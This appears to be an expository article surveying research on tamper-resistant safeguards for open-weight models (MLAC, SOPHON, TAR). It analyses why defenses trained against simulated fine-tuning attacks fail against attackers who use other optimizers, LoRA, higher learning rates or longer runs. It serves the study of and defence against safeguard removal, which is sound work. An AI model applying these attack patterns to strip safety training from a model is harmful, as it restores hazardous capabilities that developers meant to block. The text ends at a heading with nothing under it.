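# Why safeguards trained against simulated fine-tuning attacks fail against other attackers

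## Simulated attackers and what overfitting to them means

An open-weight model is an AI model with parameters (the numbers set during training) that anyone can download and change. Developers build safeguards into these models, for example by training a language model to refuse harmful requests or trying to remove its knowledge of how to make weapons. Anyone who has the parameters can try to undo the safeguards with further training. Since 2022, several research groups have tried to prevent this by simulating the attack during training. They retrain a copy of the model on harmful material, then adjust the original so that the simulated attack fails. The resulting models often resist attackers who resemble the simulated ones but fail against others, sometimes even those who changed only a routine training setting.

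### Why the safeguard has to sit in the weights

A company that serves a model over the internet can screen inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It loses these controls over any model whose parameters, usually called weights, it releases. As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, users can switch off an external filter, and nobody can recall downloaded copies. In 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found it sycophantic and apt to encourage self-harm. The company had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

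The only remaining safeguards are those the developer has trained into the weights, and further training can change those too. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. A fine-tuning attack is fine-tuning meant to remove a safeguard or restore a blocked ability. It is the most studied form of tampering, which is any change to a model's weights or internal activations that weakens a safeguard. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

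Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to increase the amount of both that an attack requires. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) counts a safeguard as successful if an attacker would rather start from scratch than use the released model. A claim that a safeguard "resists" fine-tuning therefore means little unless it specifies how much fine-tuning and data the attacker can use.

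### What a fine-tuning run consists of

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's outputs match the data. At each step the software computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the other way:

θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, and α for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. Training is slow if the learning rate is too small, but if it is too large, the weights overshoot the low point and the loss can rise. A schedule changes the learning rate during the run, for instance by raising it over the first steps and lowering it towards the end.

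The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The formula above is gradient descent, the simplest optimizer. Adam, a very common choice for language models, keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the change to each weight separately. Each step uses only a batch of examples, and a larger batch gives a less noisy gradient but takes more computation. The random seed initializes the program's random-number generator, which determines the order of the examples, among other things. Two runs that differ only in their seed still take different paths through the space of possible weights.

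Attackers short of money can use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes each original weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their scaled product to W. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA adjusts 131,072 if the shorter side of B and A is 16. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the method cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

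LoRA differs from full fine-tuning in more than scale. The AI company Thinking Machines found in *LoRA Without Regret* that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, but that its best learning rate is about ten times higher and that large batches can hurt it more. A defender who simulates only full fine-tuning therefore leaves out an attack that takes less compute, is often just as effective, and works best with quite different settings.

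### What the defender measures

To block knowledge, a defender needs a forget set, which covers the knowledge to block, and a retain set, which covers the abilities to keep. Without a retain set the problem would be trivial, since overwriting the weights with noise blocks everything. Researchers use each term for both training texts and test questions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, uses papers and documents on hazardous subjects as the forget set and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set.

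The usual test is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built with experts in biology, chemistry and computer security. *The WMDP Benchmark* contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four answers each, so guessing scores 25%. It is a proxy because its questions test knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge or leads up to it. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help a malicious user, though a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows.

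A defense has more room to lower scores in biology than in chemistry or cybersecurity. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) measured an undefended Llama-3-8B model at 70.5% on the biology questions, 47.8% on chemistry and 46.4% on cybersecurity. A perfect defense could therefore lower the biology score by about 45 points and the others by little more than 20.

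### MAML, and MAML turned around

The idea of rehearsing the attack comes from meta-learning, which means training a model so that it will later learn well. The best-known algorithm is MAML, introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017). A toy problem from that paper illustrates the method, given here in the slightly altered form used in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018). Each task is a sine wave with its own height and phase. The network sees ten points on the wave and has to predict the whole curve. Ordinary training on all the waves together is useless, because waves of random phase average to a flat line. MAML instead searches for starting weights from which a short fine-tuning run on ten points produces the right wave.

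It finds them with two nested loops. The inner loop picks a task i and fine-tunes a copy of the model on a few examples:

θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

The outer loop measures the loss of the adapted copy on fresh examples from the same task, adds up these losses over several tasks, and changes the starting weights so that the total falls:

θ ← θ − β ∇_θ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

Training computes the loss with the adapted weights θᵢ′ but updates the starting weights θ. Each task serves as a single example does in ordinary training, and researchers hold out some tasks for testing.

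A defender uses the same two loops for the opposite aim, with simulated attackers in place of tasks. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set. In the outer loop, the defender changes the starting weights so that this attack works poorly, while a second loss term protects performance on the retain set. Henderson and colleagues did this with a small language model (MLAC), SOPHON (2024) did it with image models, and Tamirisa and colleagues did it with an eight-billion-parameter language model (TAR). Tamirisa and colleagues describe their method as looking for a start far from the optimum of many attackers, whereas ordinary meta-learning looks for one close to the optimum on many tasks.

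Besides changing a sign, the reversal changes who controls the inner loop. Someone who uses a MAML model cooperates with its designer by running the kind of adaptation the designer planned for, whereas an attacker chooses the optimizer, learning rate and data, looks at the result, and tries again. Longer runs also help the attacker. Finn and colleagues found that a network trained to do well after one step kept improving with further steps, which is useful in MAML. For a defender, every step past the horizon, the number of steps in the simulated attack, gives the attacker another chance to recover what the safeguard suppressed.

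### The first-order shortcut

To update the starting weights exactly, the defender has to differentiate through the entire inner loop. For k steps of gradient descent the chain rule gives

(I − αC₀)(I − αC₁) ⋯ (I − αCₖ₋₁) ∇L(θₖ)

where I is the identity matrix and Cⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives at step j, which describes how the loss curves there. First-order MAML drops all the brackets. It computes the ordinary gradient at the adapted weights and applies it, unchanged, to the starting weights.

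Memory is the main reason to use the first-order form with a large model. Eight billion weights at two bytes each take 16 gigabytes. In the simplest implementation, computing an exact derivative through 64 steps requires storing the weights at every step, which takes about a terabyte, not counting anything else the calculation has to store. Tamirisa and colleagues ran their simulated 64-step attacks on eight processors with 640 gigabytes of memory in total, and they used the first-order form.

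In the original setting, the shortcut barely reduced accuracy. On a test of recognizing images from a single example per class, Finn and colleagues measured 48.07% accuracy with it and 48.70% without, and the computation ran about a third faster. They suggested that networks of that type are locally almost linear, so their second derivatives are close to zero. This gives a defender only limited reassurance. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) notes that the shortcut introduces a bias that cannot be removed, and a one-dimensional example shows where the bias is worst.

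Suppose the loss is a parabola with curvature c. Each inner step multiplies the distance to the minimum by (1 − αc), and after k steps the first-order gradient lacks a factor of (1 − αc)ᵏ. If αc is 0.001, that factor is 0.94 after 64 steps, and omitting it hardly matters. If αc is 0.1, the factor is about 0.001, so the first-order gradient is more than eight hundred times too large. If αc is above 1, each step jumps past the minimum, and the factor is negative when the number of steps is odd, so the first-order gradient points the wrong way. The approximation is therefore poor where the loss curves sharply. A defender who wants fine-tuning to go badly has some reason to end up in such regions, so the reassuring result on images may not carry over.

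### Three measures of harm

Let an attacker *a* be a complete fine-tuning recipe: data, optimizer, learning rate, schedule, batch size, number of steps, seed, and whether it trains all the weights or uses LoRA. Let S(a) be the WMDP score of the released model after that attack, so that higher is worse. The attacker distribution P gives the recipes from which the defender draws simulated attackers, with their probabilities. Q is the distribution of held-out attackers, the ones in a test whose settings the defender did not simulate. Three quantities then matter:

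- S_sim, the average of S(a) over the attackers the defender actually simulated.
- S_held, the average of S(a) over held-out attackers drawn from Q.
- S_max, the highest S(a) that any attacker can reach within a budget B.

One more is useful for the bookkeeping: S_P, the average over the whole of P, which a defender would measure by drawing fresh attackers from it for ever. The distance from what the defender sees in training to what a determined attacker can do then splits exactly into three parts:

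S_max − S_sim = (S_P − S_sim) + (S_held − S_P) + (S_max − S_held)

We call the parts the sampling gap, the shift gap and the worst-case gap. In the broad sense of the word, a safeguard overfits to its attacker distribution to the extent that the left-hand side is large for a budget the safeguard was meant to withstand. We restrict the definition to such budgets because every safeguard fails against an unlimited one. Statisticians would normally use "overfitting" only for the sampling gap. The numbers in the examples that follow are invented.

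**Too few attackers.** Suppose the simulated attackers differ only in their random seed, and the defender uses four seeds. After training, all four attacks leave the model at 26%. Over all possible seeds, however, one in five brings it back to 61%, so S_P is 33% and the sampling gap is 7 points. Even without any training against them, four randomly drawn seeds would all fall outside that fifth 41% of the time. With twenty seeds, this drops to about 1%. The defender also adjusts the weights to defeat the seeds in use, which makes S_sim look even better. Drawing more seeds from the same distribution shrinks the gap.

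**Attackers of a different kind.** Now suppose the defender simulates ten thousand attackers, all of whom train every weight. They average 27%, and so do fresh draws from P. The test attackers use LoRA and average 58%, so the shift gap is 31 points. The defender has to change P to close this gap, because simulating another ten thousand attackers who train every weight would not close it.

Some theory supports separating these two. In *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2021) proved that MAML's error on a task it has met before falls in proportion to 1/mn, where m is the number of training tasks and n is the number of examples in each. For an unseen task, they added a term that grows with the distance between the new task's data and the training tasks' data. Increasing m does not by itself shrink that term. Their proofs assume a loss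 shaped like a single bowl, which a language model's is not. The 1/mn result also concerns minimizing the loss after adaptation, whereas MLAC maximizes it. The distance term applies more readily to MLAC because it bounds the difference between losses on new and training tasks for any starting weights, including weights chosen to make adaptation fail. But it is an upper limit, so a distant attacker could do much better than the simulated ones but won't necessarily do so. It also covers only changes in the data, with the adaptation rule and learning rate held fixed, and an attacker can easily change both.

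**An average can hide the worst case.** Suppose fifty recipes fit the budget, and the defender and the testers each simulate all fifty equally often. Forty-nine leave the model at 26% and one restores it to 70%. Every average is 26.9%, and the sampling and shift gaps are zero. An attacker who tries the recipes in turn still gets the 70% model, after about 25 attempts on average. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps cost perhaps tens of dollars. At $20 a run, trying all fifty recipes would cost $1,000. Whether the safeguard counts as a success can therefore depend on whether B covers one run or the whole search.

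This gap seems the most awkward of the three for the basic design. Henderson and colleagues define success by the best attack in a set whose size represents the attacker's resources, but their training procedure samples attacks from a narrower set and averages over them. Tamirisa and colleagues also optimize an average. An average makes sense for MAML because nobody is choosing the tasks to make it fail. Fallah and colleagues mention a variant that minimizes the loss on the worst task instead, but a defender who adopted it would have to find the worst attacker again each time the weights changed.

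Nobody can compute S_max for a real model. Five optimizers, six learning rates, three schedules, four batch sizes, ten datasets, five seeds and a choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA already make 36,000 runs, and Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive. Any published set of attacks therefore gives only a lower limit on the worst case. S_held is easier to measure but depends on which attackers the testers include in Q. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing safeguards against tampering, reports that studies differ in their attacks, their assumptions about the attacker and their metrics. Two defenses with the same average in different papers may therefore differ greatly in strength.

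Testers can still tell the gaps apart by changing the attack in different ways. Rerunning the simulated attacks with new seeds tests the sampling gap, using a kind of attack outside P tests the shift gap, and tuning the attack against the finished model tests the worst case. If the safeguard fails even against the attackers it was trained on, the outer loop has failed to optimize its objective, perhaps because of the first-order shortcut, and none of the three gaps is the cause.

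## The first attempts, 2022 to April 2024: MLAC and SOPHON

Henderson and colleagues first posted their paper on MLAC in November 2022. A few months later, someone leaked the weights of Llama, a language model that Meta had offered only to approved users. In the version published in 2023, the researchers cite the leak as a reason to assume that weights will eventually get out. SOPHON followed in April 2024. Both methods did well in their developers' main tests, but SOPHON's supplementary results already include attackers who defeated it.

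### Task blocking

Henderson and colleagues call their goal task blocking. The released model should do its intended job as well as before but give an attacker no head start on a harmful task. They measure the head start against a model with random weights, because an attacker could always train one of those instead. For an attacker with n examples of the harmful task, it is

E(n) = max_{f∈F} M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max_{f∈F} M(f(θʳ, Dₙ))

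θ is the released weights, θʳ is random weights, Dₙ is the n examples, and M is the score on the harmful task. F is the set of training procedures the attacker has the resources to try, and each "max" picks the best of them. Suppose the best procedure reaches 80% from the released weights and 65% from random ones (invented figures). The head start is then 15 points. For a perfectly blocked model, it would be zero or below.

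This measure suits attackers who have little data. With plenty of data, even a randomly initialized network may learn the task, and a pretrained model mainly saves computation. For that case, Henderson and colleagues define a second measure, the computation saved in reaching a given score, but they leave testing it to future work.

Blocking a model only takes away the benefit of pretraining, because an attacker can still train another network on the harmful task from scratch. That would be a large loss for someone attacking a large language model, which can cost millions of dollars to pretrain, but a very small one if a randomly initialized network can learn the task from ten examples. The defender also has to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it.

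### How MLAC works

MLAC stands for meta-learned adversarial censoring. It divides the model into a body, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small final layer, or head, which turns those numbers into an answer. One head serves the desired task and another the harmful one. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a simulated attack, such as K steps of fine-tuning with Adam.
2. Run it on a copy of the body together with the harmful head.
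3. After every step k, measure the copy's loss ℓₖ on a separate batch of examples of the harmful task.
4. Measure the original model's loss ℓ_d on the desired task and update the body's weights: θ ← θ − η ∇_θ (ℓ_d − (1/K) Σₖ ℓₖ).
5. Update the attacker's starting head and learning rate so that the harmful losses go down.

The minus sign inside the brackets in step 4 negates the attacker's loss, so the update that lowers the loss on the desired task also raises the attacker's average loss. The ℓ_d term serves the same purpose as a retain set.

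Step 5 makes the simulated attacker harder to beat as training goes on by searching for the learning rate that does the most damage, so the defender doesn't have to guess it. This partly closes the worst-case gap, but only for one narrow kind of attack. Step 5 also requires computing how the attack's result depends on its learning rate. Henderson and colleagues did this with a software library that differentiates through the inner loop, which is feasible for a tiny model.

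Maximizing the loss can fail to block a harmful task that has only two possible answers. A model that labels every man a woman and every woman a man has a very high loss, but an attacker can turn it into a perfect classifier by swapping the labels. Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker recombine the model's two outputs optimally before they measure the loss. This step, which they call calibration, improved blocking modestly on average.

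### Blocking gender identification

The experiment used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender. The model had to stay good at recognizing professions but become useless for recognizing gender. Henderson and colleagues were thinking of governments that might use such software to identify members of a persecuted group. Recognizing gender from the original texts was too easy for the experiment, because a randomly initialized network reached over 90% accuracy after training on ten examples, so pretraining could hardly help. They replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their" so that pretraining would give the model an advantage for the method to remove.

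Henderson and colleagues used MLAC to train BERT-tiny, a model with about 4.4 million weights, for 50,000 rounds. Each attacker then got a limited number of labeled biographies and 50 attempts. An automatic search chose the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and frozen layers for each attempt based on earlier ones. They ran this search six times with different seeds and samples of data. They also let the attacker compare attempts on the full evaluation set, which someone with only a handful of labeled examples would not have.

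Even so, attackers did about as well with the MLAC model as with a random network, however many examples they had. Adversarial censoring, an older method that removes information from the model without simulating fine-tuning, had no apparent effect on the attackers' results. The MLAC model remained good at recognizing professions. It beat an ordinary BERT-tiny when both had few examples, but MLAC had already trained it on that task. The paper shows these results as curves, without a table of accuracies, so small differences are hard to judge.

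The number of simulated steps mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues compared 0, 4 and 16 steps, and 16 were enough to hold attackers close to the level of a random network, even though those attackers trained for up to 1,000 steps, over 60 times as many. A short simulation can therefore protect against a much longer attack, at least on this model and task.

The experiment gives useful evidence about held-out attackers because they tuned their settings against the finished model and could change things that the simulation had kept fixed. But they all used ordinary fine-tuning on biographies from the same collection. Henderson and colleagues list related datasets and adapter layers (small added layers trained in place of the whole model) as future work. BERT-tiny is also so small that pretraining probably gave it only a modest head start for the safeguard to erase.

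In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) later grouped MLAC with TAR among the defenses that rely on a short simulated attack. They argue that an attacker who trains for long enough leaves the range in which the protection holds. They tested this on six other defenses but not on MLAC.

### SOPHON's two objectives

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, worked with image classifiers of up to 54 million weights and with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. They named the method after a supercomputer that aliens use to sabotage technology on Earth in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*.

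Researchers in non-transferable learning had already trained models to do badly on a restricted domain, meaning a kind of data the developer doesn't want the model used on. They had mostly ignored what happens when someone fine-tunes such a model on that data. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, credits SOPHON with formally posing the problem of non-fine-tunable learning.

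Deng and colleagues set two objectives. Intactness means that the model should work about as well as before on its original domain. Non-fine-tunability means that fine-tuning it for the restricted domain should cost about as much as training from scratch, or more. In slightly simplified notation, they look for weights θ that minimize

−E_{φ∼Φ}[L_A(φ(θ))] + μ L_S(θ)

where φ is a fine-tuning recipe drawn from a set Φ, L_A is the loss on the restricted domain after the attack, L_S is the loss on the original domain, and μ sets the balance between them.

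This is close to MLAC's objective, but SOPHON alternates between the two terms instead of combining them in one update. In the suppression phase, three simulated attackers each fine-tune a copy of the model for 50 steps. The defender adds up their losses after every step and uses the first-order shortcut to change the original weights so that the attackers do worse. In the reinforcement phase, the defender trains the model normally on its original domain.

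By default the two phases alternate 800 times, for a total of about 2,400 simulated attacks. Each attack uses one of five learning rates and one of five batch sizes, and starts from either the whole model or the model with a new random final layer. There are only 50 such combinations, so the defender sees each one almost 50 times on average. The sampling gap should therefore be small for these settings, and attackers outside these 50 combinations are the bigger worry.

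### Choosing a loss that settles down

Deng and colleagues found that they could not simply maximize cross-entropy, the loss classifiers normally train on. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Its gradient with respect to the right answer's raw score has size 1 − p. This works well in ordinary training, where the updates shrink as the model improves. When the loss is maximized instead, the gradient grows as the model gets worse, from 0.1 when p is 0.9 to 0.999 when p is 0.001, and nothing makes the updates shrink. In their failed runs, the loss jumped abruptly or stopped being a valid number.

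Deng and colleagues proposed two replacement losses for classifiers. Inverse cross-entropy, −log(1 − p), has a gradient of size p with respect to the same score, so the gradient shrinks as the right answer becomes less likely. The other loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from uniform, and its gradient vanishes once all the answers are equally likely. They used these two losses over 200 times without any instability.

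The choice of loss also affects what the defender blocks. Inverse cross-entropy needs labels and suppresses only the task they define, so a developer could stop a model from guessing people's race from photographs but still allow other uses of them. The uniform loss needs only the images and suppresses every classification task on them.

The diffusion model needed a different loss because it predicts the noise in an image. Deng and colleagues trained it to predict values close to zero, so that it removes hardly any noise from images in the restricted domain. The gradient of this loss also shrinks as the predictions approach zero.

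### Results on images

In the main test, the classifier had learned to recognize the ten kinds of object in ImageNette, and the restricted domain was CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. CIFAR-10 also has ten classes, so guessing scores 10%. The defender and the attacker each got half of the CIFAR-10 training images. The table gives the attacker's accuracy in percent after 20 epochs, or passes through the data (5,000 steps). A model trained from scratch reached 62.7%.

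| What the attacker trained | Ordinary model | Non-transferable model | SOPHON model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 84.8 | 84.4 | 15.2 |
| New final layer only | 44.5 | 56.2 | 10.4 |
| Whole model, with a new final layer | 85.1 | 86.7 | 13.3 |

SOPHON lowered accuracy on ImageNette only from 99.6% to 96.2%. It gave similar protection with four other network designs and four other restricted domains. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the attacked model scored 19.6% at every checkpoint from the first epoch to the twentieth. The digit 1 makes up the same share of SVHN's test images, so the model was probably labeling every image as a 1, and fine-tuning seems to have had no useful effect.

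The diffusion model had been trained on CIFAR-100, a set of images of everyday objects, and Deng and colleagues tried to stop attackers from adapting it to faces. Fine-tuning brought the ordinary model's error on faces down to 0.457 in one epoch, and a model trained from scratch reached 0.479 after 20 epochs. The SOPHON model started at 0.990 and was still at 0.705 after 20 epochs. The protection was clearly strong, but the error was still falling and had dropped from 0.750 in the last five epochs, so the result is little evidence of how the protection would hold up against an attacker who kept training.

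### Which attackers were new?

Deng and colleagues state that SOPHON resists three fine-tuning methods, five optimizers, and various learning rates and batch sizes. Many of these were already part of the simulated attacks used to train it.

| Setting | Simulated in training | Tested but not simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Whole model; whole model with a new final layer | New final layer only |
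| Optimizer | Adam | Momentum, Nesterov, Adagrad, Adadelta |
| Learning rate | 0.000001, 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 | 0.000005 |
| Batch size | 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 | None |
| Length of attack | 50 steps | 4,000 to 20,000 steps |

The claim about methods provides almost no evidence about held-out attackers. The only new method was training just the final layer, which was a poor attack because it scored only 44.5% even on the ordinary model, well below training from scratch. The batch-size tests are a useful check on much longer attacks, but the simulation had included every batch size they used. The only new learning rate was very low, and an attacker would have little reason to choose it.

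The optimizers are a better test, since the simulation used only Adam. Accuracy stayed below 11% for 20 epochs with Momentum and Nesterov, which smooth the gradient over several steps. The protection started to fail with Adagrad, Adadelta and Adam, which rescale the step for each weight. After 20 epochs, the SOPHON model reached 22.2% with Adagrad, 56.4% with Adadelta and 50.2% with Adam. These figures were still rising, so Deng and colleagues trained for 30 more epochs, and accuracy reached 49.8%, 78.8% and 75.6%, respectively.

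Two of the attackers ended up 10 to 13 points above training from scratch, by the paper's calculation, and one of them used the optimizer from the simulation. The attack with Adam had made no progress after ten epochs, or about 2,500 steps, but succeeded by 12,500 steps. The simulated attacks had stopped at 50 steps. Unfamiliar optimizers therefore can't fully explain the failure, and the length of the attack must be at least part of the explanation.

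Deng and colleagues point out that these attackers needed about ten times as many epochs as training from scratch. Whether SOPHON passed therefore depends on what the attacker lacks. An attacker short of computing power has little reason to use the protected model, unless they want more accuracy than training from scratch can give. An attacker short of data gets a better model by starting from SOPHON's weights, so SOPHON does not block the task by Henderson and colleagues' first measure. Deng and colleagues themselves count any improvement over training from scratch as partial success for the attacker.

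The main results are for fine-tuning with Momentum, one of the two optimizers SOPHON resisted best. Each robustness test changed only one setting, whereas a real attacker could change several at once.

SOPHON's protection also almost disappeared at the highest learning rate tested, 0.01. After 20 epochs, the SOPHON model averaged 39.2% accuracy and the ordinary model 41.9%. Deng and colleagues set this case aside because the rate is too high for reliable fine-tuning. But the standard deviation for the SOPHON model was 34.8 points over five seeds, which suggests that some runs recovered most of the lost accuracy while others stayed near 10%, and an attacker needs only one good run. The simulated attacks used to train SOPHON also included this learning rate, though with the Adam optimizer.

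At very low learning rates the SOPHON model scored only about 1%, well below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. A model that is right so much less often than chance probably still contains information about the right answer, so the low score isn't evidence of strong protection. MLAC's calibration step was meant to catch this kind of problem, and SOPHON's uniform loss should avoid it too. Inverse cross-entropy doesn't prevent it, because it rewards the defender for making the right answer less likely than chance.

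The results with five optimizers are therefore some evidence that SOPHON resists unfamiliar attackers for a few thousand steps, but that resistance fails in the longer runs. Deng and colleagues say that SOPHON also held up in preliminary experiments with LoRA, but they give no figures and call for a fuller evaluation. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but noted that it was unclear how the results would generalize to untested cases.

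### Both methods on a language model

Tamirisa and colleagues adapted both methods to Llama-3-8B, which is about 150 times the size of SOPHON's largest classifier, to compare them with TAR. Their versions, MLAC-AR and SOPHON-AR, were meant to remove hazardous knowledge and keep the rest. The table gives percent accuracy on the WMDP questions and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The MMLU scores exclude subjects close to the blocked one. Guessing scores 25% on both tests. The last column is an average over many fine-tuning attacks.

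| Subject | Model | MMLU before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Undefended | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | MLAC-AR | 49.1 | 31.2 | 50.6 |
| | SOPHON-AR | 27.2 | 24.0 | 28.3 |
| Chemistry | Undefended | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| | MLAC-AR | 47.8 | 29.9 | 33.6 |
| | SOPHON-AR | 23.3 | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| Cybersecurity | Undefended | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| | MLAC-AR | 36.0 | 26.6 | 35.1 |
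| | SOPHON-AR | 24.4 | 24.6 | 30.4 |

SOPHON-AR has the lowest scores after the attacks, but only because it ruined the model. Its MMLU scores are close to guessing even before the attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues kept SOPHON's alternating phases and its inverse cross-entropy loss, which was meant to ensure stability, but they could not get the training to converge properly despite heavy tuning.

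MLAC-AR produced a model that still worked, but the model lost between 18 and 32 points on MMLU, and in biology the average attack recovered about half of what MLAC-AR had removed. The negated loss made training diverge, as it had for Deng and colleagues, so Tamirisa and colleagues capped the loss at about 11.76, the value for a model that assigns equal probability to all 128,256 tokens (words or parts of words) in its vocabulary. Even with the cap, the defender learned to raise the attacker's loss only in the first few steps of the simulated attack, after which the loss fell again. TAR therefore uses a different loss.

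These results show that neither method is easy to adapt to a large language model, but they are weak evidence about the original methods. Tamirisa and colleagues were comparing competing methods with their own, and their description of MLAC-AR mentions neither the learned learning rate nor the calibration step. SOPHON-AR did not leave a usable model, which is a different problem from overfitting to simulated attackers, because which attackers a defense resists only matters if the model still works.

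Independent tests of the original SOPHON seem to be scarce, but two papers from 2026 examine its general approach. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) object that the defender needs data from the task it wants to block, and developers often can't foresee that task. Their own method, which doesn't simulate an attacker, pretrains only a secret subset of the weights so that ordinary fine-tuning disturbs the rest. The protection is fairly mild so far. On a sentence sentiment test, a 1.1-billion-parameter model scored 76.0% after full fine-tuning with this defense and 83.1% without it.

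In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four newer defenses from the same line of research, mostly on image models. They changed the attacker's data, the training settings, or the starting weights (without altering what the model computes). Each kind of change substantially weakened the protection, and in many cases the defended model relearned the blocked ability nearly as well as an undefended one.

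## TAR, August 2024: meta-learning applied to a large language model

MLAC and SOPHON were developed on small models, and both did badly when Tamirisa and colleagues adapted them to Llama-3-8B. They designed TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, for a model of that size and posted their paper on 1 August 2024. Within a week, they released the code and the defended models through a public repository, *tamper-resistance* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), so anyone could try to break them. They published revised results in February 2025, after Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that the outcome of longer attacks depended on the order of the training examples.

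The revised paper assumes an attacker who has the weights and enough compute for about 500 steps of fine-tuning, but not a large fraction of the compute used for pretraining. It leaves out jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a safeguard without changing the weights.

### Scrambling the knowledge first

TAR has two stages. It begins with an ordinary safeguard that doesn't need to survive fine-tuning. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used one of their own, called random mapping. Llama-3-8B keeps a list of numbers for each token of a text, and every layer of the network reads that list and adds to it. Random mapping gives each token a fixed random vector r. It then trains the model so that, on text from the forget set, the token's internal list h lines up with r. The loss is

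1 − |cos(h, r)| + L_LM

where cos(h, r) is 1 or −1 if the two vectors lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. L_LM is the usual language-model loss on the retain set. With a perfect fit, the direction of h would depend almost entirely on the token itself and hardly at all on the words around it, which should leave the model little to answer a question with.

Random mapping lowered the biology score on WMDP from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to what guessing would score. The average fine-tuning attack then raised it back to 61.6%. The second stage, tamper-resistance training, is meant to prevent that recovery.

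### One round of tamper-resistance training

Tamirisa and colleagues repeat the following round 750 times:

1. Draw one of the simulated attackers.
2. Let it fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, passing through weights θ₁, θ₂, …, θ₆₄.
3. At regular points along the way, for example every fourth step, compute a tamper-resistance loss L_TR(θₖ) on forget-set text that the attacker did not train on.
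4. Average the gradients of those losses to get g_TR.
5. Compute g_retain, the gradient of the retain loss at the original weights.
6. Update the original weights: θ ← θ − η(λ_TR g_TR + λ_retain g_retain).

The constants λ_TR and λ_retain set the balance between resisting attacks and keeping the model useful. For biology they are 4 and 1.

For step 3, the defender sets aside a fifth of each forget dataset. Nichol and colleagues had found that first-order meta-learning works worse if the inner and outer loops share examples. Every point in a round uses the same batch of held-out text, so differences between the losses come from the attack, not the choice of examples.

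The retain loss has two parts:

L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_G(x)‖²

The first part keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text x. The second penalizes any difference between the model's activations on that text and those of model G, which random mapping produced. In the first version of the paper, Tamirisa and colleagues reported that removing the second part lowered general accuracy on MMLU from 54.9% to 49.6%.

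### What the gradient leaves out

The defender needs to know how a small change in the starting weights would alter the loss after the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues write the attack as the starting weights plus a displacement:

attack(θ) = θ + Δ(θ)

A simulated attack changes the model's weights from θ to θ + Δ. The exact derivative of the attacked weights with respect to θ is I + ∂Δ/∂θ. TAR uses a straight-through estimator, which treats Δ as a constant and so drops the second term. This applies the first-order approximation from meta-learning to fine-tuning attacks, and it is similarly inaccurate where the loss curves sharply.

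Using the estimator means assuming that the attacker would make the same change to the weights from any nearby starting point. The update can therefore shift where the attack ends up, but it contains no information about how to change the attacker's path. The defender learns how that path has changed only by simulating another attack in the next round.

TAR also saves computation by reusing each simulated attack. The first 20 steps of a 64-step attack are the same as a 20-step attack, so one run contains attacks of every length from 1 to 64. Running each length separately would take 1 + 2 + … + 64 = 2,080 steps, about 32 times as many.

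The saving reduces variety, as Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge when they call the extra attacks non-independent, because all the points on one path share a dataset, a learning rate and an order of examples. If the defender measures every fourth step, 750 rounds produce 12,000 points but only 750 separate attacks, or about 125 for each of the six biology attackers. Half of those points also come from attacks of 32 steps or fewer, although the paper's threat model allows attackers up to 500.

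### From cross-entropy to entropy

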